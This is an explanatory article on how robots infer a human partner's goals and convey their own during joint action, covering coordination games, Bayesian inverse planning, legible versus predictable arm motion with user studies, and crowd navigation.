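# How robots model a human partner's goals and beliefs when they act together

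## Acting together as a coordination problem

When a person and a robot carry a table together, or approach each other in a corridor, the best action for each depends on what the other is about to do. The robot therefore needs a model of the person that estimates what they want, how they will react and sometimes what they know. Most such models draw on a few ideas from game theory, psychology and philosophy, which the corridor example illustrates most simply.

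Ana and Ben walk towards each other in a narrow hallway, and each has to step aside. Because they face each other, they pass if both step to their own right or both step to their own left. If one steps right and the other left, they end up on the same side and block each other. Game theorists write this as a table with two rows and two columns. The first number in each cell is how well the outcome suits Ana, and the second is how well it suits Ben.

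| | Ben steps to his right | Ben steps to his left |
|---|---|---|
| Ana steps to her right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana steps to her left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination problem because each person's best action depends on the other's, and two combinations work. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning neither person would gain by changing sides alone.

Ana and Ben already want the same thing, so more good will would not solve their problem. If each cared about the other's progress as much as their own, every 1 in the table would become a 2, every 0 would stay a 0, and the problem would be unchanged. Ana has no reason to expect Ben to go right rather than left. If she thinks the two equally likely, she expects either of her own moves to work half the time. This uncertainty leads to the familiar shuffle in which both people swap sides at the same moment and block each other again.

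Something outside the table has to break the tie, such as an early, visible move by Ana or a shared habit of keeping right. The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of social convention on problems of this kind. A robot can follow a local custom where there is one. But many shared tasks have none, such as deciding who walks backwards with the table, and the robot then has to go by what its partner does.

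### What partners need to represent

Psychologists call such activities joint action. Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006), in *Joint action*, defined it as two or more agents coordinating their actions in space and time to bring about a change in the world, a working definition that later writers often reuse. Sebanz and colleagues proposed that success depends on sharing representations, predicting the other's actions, and combining the predicted effects of one's own and the other's actions.

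An experiment by Knoblich and Jordan, which Sebanz and colleagues review, illustrates why partners need to combine the effects of their actions. Participants had to keep a circle on top of a dot that moved across a screen and turned abruptly at the edges. The best strategy was to stop the circle short of the edge and catch the dot on its way back. In the joint version, one partner controlled the button for speeding up and the other the button for slowing down, so neither could carry out the strategy alone. Pairs improved with practice, but they matched people working alone only when tones let them hear when their partner pressed a button.

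Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010) argue in *A minimal architecture for joint action* that an agent need represent only the goal, her own task, and the fact that her task alone will not achieve the goal. They write this as "ME + X", where X may be another agent or some other force. A person lifting one handle of a picnic basket can manage on that basis, and perhaps a chimpanzee can too. In one study, two chimpanzees succeeded in getting food that they could reach only by pulling both ends of a rope at about the same time. Vesper and colleagues point out that each animal may simply have waited until the rope tensed, without understanding the other's task.

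Representing a partner's task helps people predict what the partner will do, and adults tend to do it even when it slows them down. Where prediction is hard, people also use what Vesper and colleagues call coordination smoothers, such as exaggerating a movement or making it less variable. Robots can do something similar. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish legible motion, which lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

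Philosophers have mostly required more than the psychologists' minimum. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) argues that strangers who avoid colliding on a crowded sidewalk are not walking together, even if each responds closely to the other's expectations. Acting together involves a shared intention, which he builds from the ordinary intentions of individuals. If two people share an intention to travel to Boston, each intends that they travel there together, and that this come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the trunk of a car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other on the way. Other things equal, each will keep the intention only as long as the other does. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

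The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry illustrates the requirement about detailed plans with two people who both intend to paint a house, but one intends to paint it green all over and the other purple, so they do not yet share an intention to paint it. Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together, and leaves open whether people could also do so through other mechanisms. He also allows that much of the content of these conditions may be tacit.

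By Bratman's standard, Ana and Ben do not act together in the hallway, while two friends carrying a table usually do. A robot's designer can follow either of the two accounts or choose something in between. A robot holding one handle of a basket could respond to the force on the handle without representing anything about the person. If the robot and the person have to divide up a recipe, the robot needs some representation of the person's plan so that it can fit its own plan to it.

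### Reading a goal from movement

Goal inference means estimating what someone is trying to achieve from their actions so far. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, explain why this is harder than it feels. A friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and an observer can't tell which from the pouring alone. Predicting actions from a goal is just as uncertain, since someone who wants coffee could in principle begin by planting a coffee bush. Both are inverse problems, in which the evidence fits too many answers and an observer needs a further assumption to choose among them.

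Roboticists adopted the principle of rational action, the assumption that an agent will pursue its goal by the most efficient means the situation allows. Infants seem to expect this too. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes an experiment in which infants repeatedly watched a small circle "jump" over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. The infants looked longer, a usual sign of surprise, when the small circle still jumped than when it took the new, straight route. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) argues that one-year-olds apply the principle without attributing any mental states to the agent. This suits engineering because a program that applies the principle needs only a list of goals, a map of the obstacles and a measure of efficiency.

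The principle misleads an observer who has missed something about the situation. Csibra and Gergely describe a friend who pours hot coffee back and forth between two cups, washing the empty one each time. This looks pointless to an observer who hasn't noticed that it cools the coffee.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation. A planning program takes a goal and works out which actions would reach it. Inverse planning runs such a program for each candidate goal and compares how well each goal accounts for the actions observed. Bayes' rule does the comparing:

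P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability of the goal before anyone has moved. P(actions | goal) is the probability that a person with that goal would act as this person did. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the robot computes the product for every goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

To get P(actions | goal), the method needs a cost function, a rule that gives each possible movement or plan a number, lower for those an efficient agent would prefer. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a step cost 1 and a diagonal step √2. People do not always take the cheapest route, so the calculation uses a noisily rational model (also called Boltzmann-rational), in which a person chooses better actions exponentially more often but not always:

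P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β · cost)

An action's cost includes the cost of getting from there to the goal. The parameter β sets how strongly cost influences the person's choice. When β = 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the lowest-cost action approaches 1.

Suppose a person crosses a lobby towards door A or door B, and a robot gives each door a probability of 0.5. At each step the person can move towards A or towards B. If the goal is A, the move towards A has a cost 1.1 lower than the other move; if the goal is B, the reverse holds. With β = 1, someone heading for A is exp(1.1), or about 3, times as likely to step towards A as towards B, so they step towards A with probability 0.75. Someone heading for B does so with probability 0.25. When the person steps towards A, the robot multiplies each door's prior probability by the probability of that step, which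 gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for A and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for B. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. A second step towards A gives 0.75 × 0.75 for A and 0.25 × 0.25 for B, which raises the probability of A to 0.9.

With β = 2, one step would have been enough to reach 0.9, and with β = 0.5, two steps would have reached only 0.75. A robot that sets β too high draws a firm conclusion from a stray step, while one that sets it too low learns slowly even from someone whose path is clear.

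To test whether people infer goals this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through simple mazes with three marked goals, stopped each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. The participants' ratings correlated at 0.82 with a version of the model in which the dot keeps one goal throughout, and at 0.97 with a version in which the goal can occasionally change. A crude rule that looks only at the latest move reached 0.96, so these ratings do little to distinguish it from the changing-goal version.

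The evidence for inverse planning comes mainly from the few mazes where it and the latest-move rule make different predictions. In some of these, the dot had walked around a wall even though a gap in the wall offered a shorter way to goal B. Its latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well, but participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. Inverse planning reproduced this result, while the latest-move rule predicted about equal ratings.

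The one-goal model matched people best at β = 0.5, and the model with changing goals at β = 2. The one-goal model had no way to represent a change of mind, so it could account for a detour only as noise. A low fitted β may therefore mean that a person is erratic, or that the model lacks the right explanation for the person's actions.

### Planning while the goal is hidden

A robot that assigns a probability of 0.75 to the person wanting door A must still decide what to do. The standard model for that decision is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible situations, the robot's available actions, how each action is likely to change the situation, what the robot is likely to observe, and how good or bad each outcome is. Part of the situation is hidden from the robot, in this case which door the person wants. The robot keeps a probability distribution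 over the hidden part and updates it by Bayes' rule. Engineers usually call this distribution a "belief", but "the robot's estimate" is clearer when the human's beliefs also matter. Solving a POMDP means finding a rule that gives the best action for every possible estimate, considering both immediate and later consequences.

Suppose the robot has to open the right door in time, with a penalty of 10 for opening the wrong one and 1 for each step it waits. If each door has a 0.5 probability of being right, opening one immediately carries an average penalty of 5. Waiting one step raises the probability for one of the doors to 0.75, which reduces the expected penalty to 3.5, made up of 1 for the wait and 2.5 for the remaining risk. A second wait isn't worthwhile, because it would raise the expected penalty from that point from 2.5 to about 2.9. The same arithmetic can favour a small movement that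 the robot makes mainly to see how the person responds.

With five possible actions and five possible observations at each step, a ten-step plan has about 95 trillion branches. This is too many to search exhaustively, so practical systems use approximations.

### The regress, and ways to cut it short

The lobby example ignored the possibility that the person at the doors is watching the robot. In the hallway, Ana's best step depends on what she expects Ben to do, which depends on what Ben expects her to do, which depends on what Ben thinks she expects of him. People can follow a few rounds of "I think that you think that I think" because they have a theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes and wants. But more rounds do not help them choose between left and right, because whichever side everyone expects is the best choice at every level.

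*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes the full problem as a game between the robot and the person. Each has a reward that depends on both players' actions, and neither necessarily knows the other's reward. The paper then surveys simpler substitutes, which differ mainly in how much influence they give the person.

The crudest approach is for the robot to treat the person as an obstacle and keep clear. It requires almost no psychology, but Dragan notes that it makes autonomous cars too cautious, so they get stuck at four-way stops or never manage to merge.

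A robot can forecast what the person will do and plan its own actions around that forecast. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) describes such a planner. The robot uses its forecast to compute the probability of a collision, chooses a sequence of actions, and updates the forecast by Bayes' rule as it watches the person move. The robot can also assume, more optimistically, that the person shares its objective and will carry out their half of the best joint plan. People soon depart from that plan, but Dragan reports that the assumption works well if the robot keeps replanning. In an online study, 234 participants each worked with a robot avatar to divide up the stops on a route. Teams finished significantly faster when the avatar recomputed the joint plan after each stop than when it kept its original plan.

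A forecast that stays the same whatever the robot does cannot represent someone stepping aside for the robot, so some models let the person's predicted actions depend on the robot's. In *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), the probabilities for the person's next action depend on the history of the encounter and on the robot's next action, so the robot can compare the likely responses to several plans before choosing one. Dragan gives the example of a robot handing over a mug. People tend to grasp it in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist an arm to put it on a shelf. A robot that anticipates this can hold the mug so that the comfortable grasp also works for putting it on the shelf. Leader-follower planning applies the same idea to an autonomous car that merges because it expects the driver behind to slow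 down. These models assume that the person treats the robot's plan as settled, but real drivers try to change it.

Treating the person as an equal player would also allow for that. Dragan gives three reasons not to do so: solving the full game takes too much computation, the game can have many equilibria and the robot can't tell which one the person has in mind, and people don't make everyday decisions by solving games. She raises the second problem for players whose rewards differ, but it also arises in the hallway, where Ana and Ben want exactly the same thing. Their game has three equilibria, in which both go right, both go left, or each tosses a coin. A robot in Ana's place could compute all three but would still have to watch which way Ben leans to choose a side.

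## Legible and predictable motion when an arm reaches for one of two cups

A robot can move first and make its own choice clear, instead of waiting to infer its partner's. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that are close together, and a person has to fetch the ingredients that go with that cup. The person can start as soon as they know which cup the arm is heading for. Here the person infers the robot's goal, and the robot needs a model of that inference to choose a movement that helps.

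### Two inferences in opposite directions

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa argued in 2013 that a robot may have to choose between moving the way people expect and making its intentions clear. Dragan and Srinivasa set out the full mathematics a year later.

Predictable motion suits an observer who already knows which cup the arm will grasp and infers how it will move, while legible motion suits one who has to infer the cup from the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the difference to handwriting. People make some effort to write legibly for other readers, but in a diary they use their everyday scrawl, which is predictable because a friend who opened the diary would expect it.

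If the cups are far apart, a direct reach works both for an observer who knows the goal and for one who has to infer it. If the cups are close together, direct reaches to either one start out almost the same. An observer who knows the goal still expects a direct reach, but an observer who doesn't know it can't tell which cup the arm is reaching for until the hand has nearly arrived.

### From a partial movement to a probability

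Dragan and Srinivasa use a cost function C to score each path the hand might take. They treat the lowest-cost path as the most predictable and give every path a probability proportional to exp(−C), as in the noisily rational model with β = 1.

An observer who sees the hand travel from its start S to a point Q has to judge how well that movement fits each goal G. In principle this means adding up the probabilities of all the ways the hand might continue from Q to G, and comparing the total with the one for all paths from S to G. Dragan and Srinivasa simplify both sums by keeping only the cheapest path in each. They write V_G(Q) for the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G; V_G is known as the value function for that goal. The probability of a goal is then

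P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path from S to Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The numerator depends on the cost of reaching G by way of the observed movement, and the denominator depends on the cost of reaching it by the best path from the start. A goal is improbable if the movement so far is a wasteful way to approach it. The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so the comparison between goals depends only on how much the movement has reduced the remaining cost of reaching each one.

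In this example, the cost is path length, the hand starts at (0, 0), the left cup is at (−1, 4) and the right cup is at (1, 4). The arm is reaching for the right cup, and the observer at first thinks both cups are equally likely. Both are 4.12 units from the start. Halfway along the straight path, the hand is at (0.5, 2), which is 2.06 units from the right cup and 2.50 from the left. The observer's probability that the arm is reaching for the right cup is then exp(−2.06) / (exp(−2.06) + exp(−2.50)), or about 0.61. If the hand passes through (1.5, 2) instead, it is still 2.06 units from the right cup but 3.20 from the left, and the probability rises to about 0.76. This path is 4.56 units long, about 11% longer than the straight one.

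A legible path should make the right goal probable early. The legibility score is therefore an average of the true goal's probability over the whole movement, with extra weight on the beginning:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is often the time remaining. A rough version of the score uses the probability at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the movement, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The bent path in this table runs straight to (1.5, 2) and then straight to the cup, and each part takes half the time.

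| | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three-quarters of the way | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Path through (1.5, 2) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

On the bent path, the observer is as sure of the goal after a quarter of the movement as they would be after half of the straight one. But the bent path is less predictable. For an observer who knows the goal, it is exp(−0.44), or about 0.65, times as probable as the straight path.

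### Exaggeration, and where to stop it

To find a legible path for the hand, the planner represents each path as a row of points and starts with the most predictable path. It then uses gradient ascent, repeatedly calculating which small shift of the points would raise the legibility score fastest and making that shift while keeping the path smooth. With each repetition, the path bows further outwards, away from the other cup. Animators call this exaggeration and count it among the basic principles of their craft. Dragan and Srinivasa gave the planner no rule about exaggeration, so it results only from raising the legibility score.

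The path has to bow more when the cups are closer together. If three cups stand in a row and the arm wants the middle one, the most legible path is straight, because a lean to either side would suggest an outer cup. The legible path can also pass closer to an obstacle on the table than people expect, if that helps to distinguish the two goals. The planner can stop at a path that no small change improves, even though a better one exists, so its answer may depend on the path it started with.

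Without constraints, the procedure exaggerates the arm's motion too much. In the example, a path through (3, 2) raises the halfway probability to 0.84 but is 56% longer than the straight path. A path through (10, 2) raises it to 0.88 but is nearly five times as long. The formula still rates this second path as an improvement, but a real observer would have decided at a much smaller detour that the arm was broken or going somewhere else. The formula can't represent that conclusion because the two cups are the only goals it includes, and their probabilities must add up to 1.

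Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, dealt with this by adding a "trust region", a limit on how costly the path may become:

C(path) ≤ cost limit

The planner raises the legibility score as before, but once the path reaches the cost limit, it considers only changes that keep the cost within that limit. In the example, a limit of 4.6 would allow the path through (1.5, 2) and rule out the one through (3, 2). (Dragan and Srinivasa call the limit β, but it is unrelated to the β of the noisily rational model.) The limit keeps the planner to paths for which the model of the observer is roughly right, but it does not correct the model itself. Only tests with people can show how high the limit can be set before the model stops being roughly right.

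### Tests with people watching videos

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them videos of a reach for one of two nearby objects. The character reaching was a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a person whose head was outside the frame so that viewers could not follow their gaze. Each character made a direct reach and a curved reach that scored higher for legibility.

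To measure predictability, the researchers told participants the goal, asked them to draw the path they expected, and then had them rate from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Direct reaches scored 0.8 points higher on average than curved ones. To measure legibility, the researchers asked other participants to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. A score that combined speed and correctness averaged 6.75 for curved reaches and 5.73 for direct ones. Guessing at random moments would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the type of path accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's responses in each measure (η² = .02).

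The curved reach made HERB's goal easier to guess, as the theory predicts. But participants did not find HERB's direct reach more predictable than its curved one. Some had drawn straight lines for the robot, and others had drawn something close to the curve. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people without a technical background how HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big it would have to come round from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another thought the robot would be more careful than a human. A third expected it to move one joint at a time, a fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it might push against the other object for support.

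The legibility and predictability scores both depend on the cost function that the observer has in mind, which is a problem for the whole method. People may expect a dot to minimize path length or squared speed, but each observer may have a different cost function for an unfamiliar robot. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that the robot could learn the function from movements that the observer demonstrates, or that people could get used to how the robot moves. In their early tests, familiarity helped with some motions but had severe limits, especially with less natural ones.

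People who watched the human character's curved reach usually named the right object, but they took longer to answer than with the dot or HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa think observers have such firm expectations of human movement that even slightly odd motion lowers their confidence. If so, a human-looking robot would need a tighter cost limit than a dot.

A second study, with the dot alone, compared the direct path with six legible ones to find out what the cost limit should be. The six limits doubled from 10 to 320. Each participant saw only one path, in a video slowed to 28 seconds, and 297 gave valid answers. Legibility rose with the limit and peaked at 40. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct path, and the effect (η² = .2) was much larger than in the first study. The figure of 40 applies only to this scene and this cost function.

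Legibility did not fall significantly beyond the peak, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to. With the highest limit, people either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the end, when the dot had almost arrived, so the measure may have missed any confusion they felt in between. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. They were more accurate and more confident with the limit of 40 than with the direct path or the limit of 320. Those who saw the 320 path were also much more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

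### Making tea with a robot

In video studies, participants only guess what the robot is reaching for. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 18 people a task that depended on that guess. The robot fetched a coloured cup, the participant gathered the matching tea ingredients from colour-coded bins, and both put their items on a tray. Each person filled four orders with each of three types of motion, which the researchers described to them only as different "programs".

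Besides predictable and legible motion, the experiment included functional motion, which only has to reach the goal without collisions. A standard planner produces it by trying random arm positions and linking them into a path to the cup, so the arm may twist and turn on the way. Dragan and colleagues generated several functional paths for each reach and picked the least legible, so their results show functional motion at close to its worst. All three types of motion took the same time, so if people answered sooner for one type, it was not because the reach was quicker.

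The critical test was the third order, in which the cups stood close together and far from the robot. Dragan and colleagues measured coordination time, from when the arm started moving until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33% shorter with legible than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. Coordination took far longer with functional motion than with either of the other two. In the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well.

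Total task time improved less. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not significant (p = .27). In video recordings, some participants who had guessed the cup early hesitated and looked back at the arm to make sure. An early guess saves time only if the person is willing to act on it. People might become more willing after working with the same robot repeatedly, but the participants had only a few minutes with each type of motion.

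When Dragan and colleagues asked the 18 participants which program was fastest, easiest and preferable, they clearly favored legible motion, with 12 preferring it. Ratings of trust, fluency and safety were at most slightly higher for legible than for predictable motion, and the differences were not significant. Both did much better than functional motion. Some people attributed motives to the robot when it moved functionally. One complained that it "tricked me", and others thought it was searching for a cup.

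Participants tended to rate the curved reach as more predictable than the direct one, even though the curved reach should, by definition, match expectations less well and the practice round had used direct reaches. Their ratings of predictability and legibility were strongly correlated (r = .91). Some participants described the curved path as direct or efficient, and some said incorrectly that the direct path had first headed for the other cup.

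Dragan and colleagues concluded that people rationalise: when they find a movement easy to work with, they come to believe it is what they would have expected. To check, the researchers asked 16 people online, who did not have to guess the cup or make tea, to imagine the reach and then choose the video that matched it. About 70% of the choices were the direct reach. So a questionnaire given after a shared task may not measure predictability, because people's memory of what they expected has already changed. The loss of predictability may also bother a working partner less than one would expect from the mathematics.

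Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues also had people act on what they inferred in a later experiment, *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*. Eighteen students each emptied cups together with a robot, which chose one of two bins, and the student had to pour into the same one. In half of the conditions, the robot also tracked the student's hand to predict which cup they would take. Students rated the team as more fluent and the robot as more capable when its motion was legible. They also inferred the bin faster, but this difference was only marginally significant (p < .09). In the tea experiment, legible motion had clearly improved speed but hardly changed the fluency ratings. The two results may be compatible, because an experiment with 18 people can easily miss a modest effect, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

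### When a curved path does not help

People rarely exaggerate their own reaches to signal which object they want. *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which 14 people reached for one of two bottles standing 5 cm apart, once normally and once to show an observer which bottle they wanted, in either order. When people tried to communicate, their reach took 750 milliseconds instead of 650, and the hand was fully open after 59% of the movement instead of 71%. Many also changed their grip, for instance by taking the far bottle from above. Noticeable detours appeared only in a few cases where one bottle was partly in the way of the other. In the pilot phase, the people who exaggerated strongly already knew the research.

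Kebüde and colleagues then built these habits into videos of a simulated arm and asked 30 people to stop each video when they could name the target. The score was the fraction of the video that had played before a correct guess, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better. Exaggeration on its own made the goal harder to read, with an average score of 0.63 compared with 0.53 for a plain reach. The best result, 0.44, came from combining all the cues, including exaggeration.

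This does not directly refute the legibility formula, since Kebüde and colleagues modelled their curve on one participant's movements and did not optimise it. They also point out that their viewers saw a flat picture from a single angle, which makes a sideways curve hard to judge. But they cite similar evidence from other studies. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2016 that straight motions conveyed intent better than curved ones. Also in 2016, Bodden and colleagues found that straight or simple motions can be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how human-like the robot is.

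The formula assumes that the observer sees the hand's exact position, but what a person sees depends on their viewpoint. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) replaced this assumption with a model of what a person can see from a particular place. Their planner allows for uncertainty about depth and for objects that hide part of the robot. In large user studies, its motions were significantly more legible than those planned under the original assumption. *Legible Robot Pointing* describes a similar result for a robot that points at objects. Optimising for legibility never made its gestures less clear, but how much it helped varied with the viewpoint.

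Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten published legibility scores with people's guesses. They designed the arm movements by hand so that no score had an advantage, and showed parts of them to 640 people online. Most scores correlated only moderately with how often people guessed right, with coefficients of around 0.5 in absolute value. In another test, 102 more people watched a simulated arm filmed from three angles, and Dragan and Srinivasa's score correlated negatively with their guesses. That score does not account for the viewing angle, and it ranked the straighter movement as more legible although people found the other one clearer. The test used only two movements, so it shows that the score can fail but not how often.

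Most experiments also use tidy tables. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real robot arms reach for one of five objects in a row or one of 20 objects in a jumble. Participants' guesses were much further from the right object on the cluttered table. The researchers compared an established legible planner with a new one, which steers the hand away from all objects except the target. The two did about equally well on the tidy table, but the new planner was significantly better in the clutter. People were still unsure of the target early in the movement, and many said they would have preferred smoother or straighter motion. Good results with two cups may therefore not predict how well a planner works in a real kitchen.

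### Learning legible motion from examples

One response to these difficulties is to learn the model of the observer from data instead of writing it by hand. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a way to do this. More recent systems use diffusion models to learn the movements themselves. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a movement remains that resembles those in its training examples. In *Legibility Diffuser*, Bronars, Cheng and Xu trained one on human demonstrations and steered its output towards the most legible of them.

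A shorter path may be better than the most legible one when a robot has little time, and in a contest it may be better to hide the robot's goal. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, therefore built a system with an adjustable setting, from −1 for the most ambiguous motion through 0 for predictable motion to 1 for the most legible. They generated curves of many shapes, scored each by how probable the true goal was given the hand's positions, and trained the model to produce a path for any requested score. At the top setting it matched *Legibility Diffuser* in simulated reaching. No people took part, so we don't know whether an observer would notice the difference between two settings.

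*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses automatically between legible and efficient motion. The system checks whether another object lies inside an ellipse that stretches from the hand towards the target. If one does, a small add-on network pushes the motion towards the most legible fifth of the training examples. Otherwise, a second add-on network pushes it towards the most efficient fifth. The method can add both styles to an existing robot controller without retraining its main model.

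Jacquet Crétides and colleagues evaluated the system with a score that combines distance from the wrong object with efficiency, giving more weight to distance when the objects are close together. In ambiguous block-reaching scenes, the system scored 0.58, compared with 0.61 for *Legibility Diffuser* and 0.52 for an ordinary diffusion model. In unambiguous scenes, it scored 0.74, compared with 0.43 for *Legibility Diffuser* and 0.61 for the ordinary model. They also ran it on a real arm, where planning took about five seconds, but left a study with human observers to future work.

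Distance from the wrong object is a weak substitute for such a study, because it is high for the kind of sideways curve that made guesses worse in the videos of Kebüde and colleagues. These systems can reproduce the style of movement that earlier formulas count as legible, but their scores do not show that people read it correctly.

Some recent studies do involve people, in different roles. In *ExpressMM* (2026), observers watched a live demonstration of a mobile robot with an arm helping someone else, then rated their impressions of the robot. It also talked and gestured, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of its path. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies in which legible motion drew more informative feedback from people supervising a robot. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 15 people shared control of a real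 arm with an assistance system, and the arm's motion showed them which goal the system had inferred from their commands.

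## Passing a person in a hallway

A person walking toward a robot in a hallway has to choose a side before the two meet, whereas someone watching a robot arm reach for a cup can stand still until they know which cup it is heading for. Where the robot can go in the hallway depends on how the person reacts to it, and a planner that ignores those reactions may find no path.

### Why a robot freezes in a crowd

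Trautman and Krause (2010) described the best-known failure of this kind, the "freezing robot" problem, in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe and the robot stops, although there is usually a way through.

Part of the trouble is that when a planner predicts each pedestrian separately, from their position and speed, its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks, until the places where someone might be cover the whole floor. Many researchers therefore tried to predict individuals more precisely. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better individual predictions cannot be enough. Suppose several people approach shoulder to shoulder, and the robot can predict exactly where each of them would walk if it were not there. The row has no gap, so the robot has to go around or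 stop, even if the people would let it through. People get through dense crowds because they make room for one another, and separate predictions leave that out.

The remedy is to predict everyone at once, including the robot. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, start with a probability distribution over the paths that each walker would take alone. They multiply these distributions together, and then by an interaction term ψ:

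p(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × p(person 2's path) × …

For each pair of walkers and each moment, ψ contains a factor that is close to 1 when the two are far apart and drops towards 0 when they nearly touch. The program looks for the most probable combination of paths, and the robot takes the next step of its own path in that combination.

Suppose two people approach a robot side by side. Without the pair, the robot would go straight with probability 0.9 and edge along the wall with probability 0.1. Without the robot, the pair would stay together with probability 0.8 and part with probability 0.2. Let ψ be 0.01 if the robot goes straight and the pair stays together, and 1 otherwise.

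| | The pair stays together | The pair parts |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes straight | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.007 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Robot edges along the wall | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

A planner that predicts the pair's motion separately from the robot's computes an 80% chance of collision on the straight path and rejects it. In the joint model, the most probable outcome is that the robot goes straight and the pair moves apart. If the robot does go straight, the model gives a 96% chance that they move apart. That figure comes entirely from ψ, which encodes the assumption that people avoid collisions. The pair has not yet done anything to support it, and if they haven't seen the robot, it is much too high.

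Trautman and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to cross 6 metres of floor. They completed 488 runs with several planners and with human drivers. A run counted as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. With separate predictions, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe, compared with 19% of 108 runs with the joint model. With a simpler joint model, which did not represent the several places a customer might be heading for, 28% of 89 runs were unsafe. The separate planner did represent those places, so allowing for cooperation helped more than predicting individuals in detail.

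The separate planner rarely froze, but it tended to creep along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. Another planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for people, was always safe but could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably affected how the crowd behaved, though this was true for all the planners.

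Freezing is still a problem. *Frozone*, a 2020 planner that avoids places where the robot might get stuck, made freezing rarer but could not rule it out without human cooperation. According to *NavThinker* (2026), many planners still take predictions from separately trained models as fixed inputs. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) describes a system that estimates how cooperative each pedestrian is and adjusts how far ahead the robot plans.

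### Why the destination is the wrong thing to convey

When a robot meets one person in a hallway, the only choice is whether to pass on the left or the right, as it was for Ana and Ben. A robot that fails to predict the person can end up in the same shuffle, which *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini et al., 2021) calls the "reciprocal dance". The person also has to predict the robot, so legible motion should help if it conveys something the person needs to know.

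Most planners for legible navigation have conveyed the robot's destination, as in the cup example. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, point out that this achieves little in a corridor. Suppose a robot starts at one end of a 5-metre hallway, and its only possible destinations are the two ends. After driving one metre straight ahead, it is a metre closer to the far end and a metre away from the near end. If both ends were equally likely at first, the formula for the cups now gives the far end a probability of 0.88. A swerve of the same length would gain less ground and convey the destination less well. The efficient path is therefore already the most legible, so a robot that optimises this kind of legibility drives down the middle.

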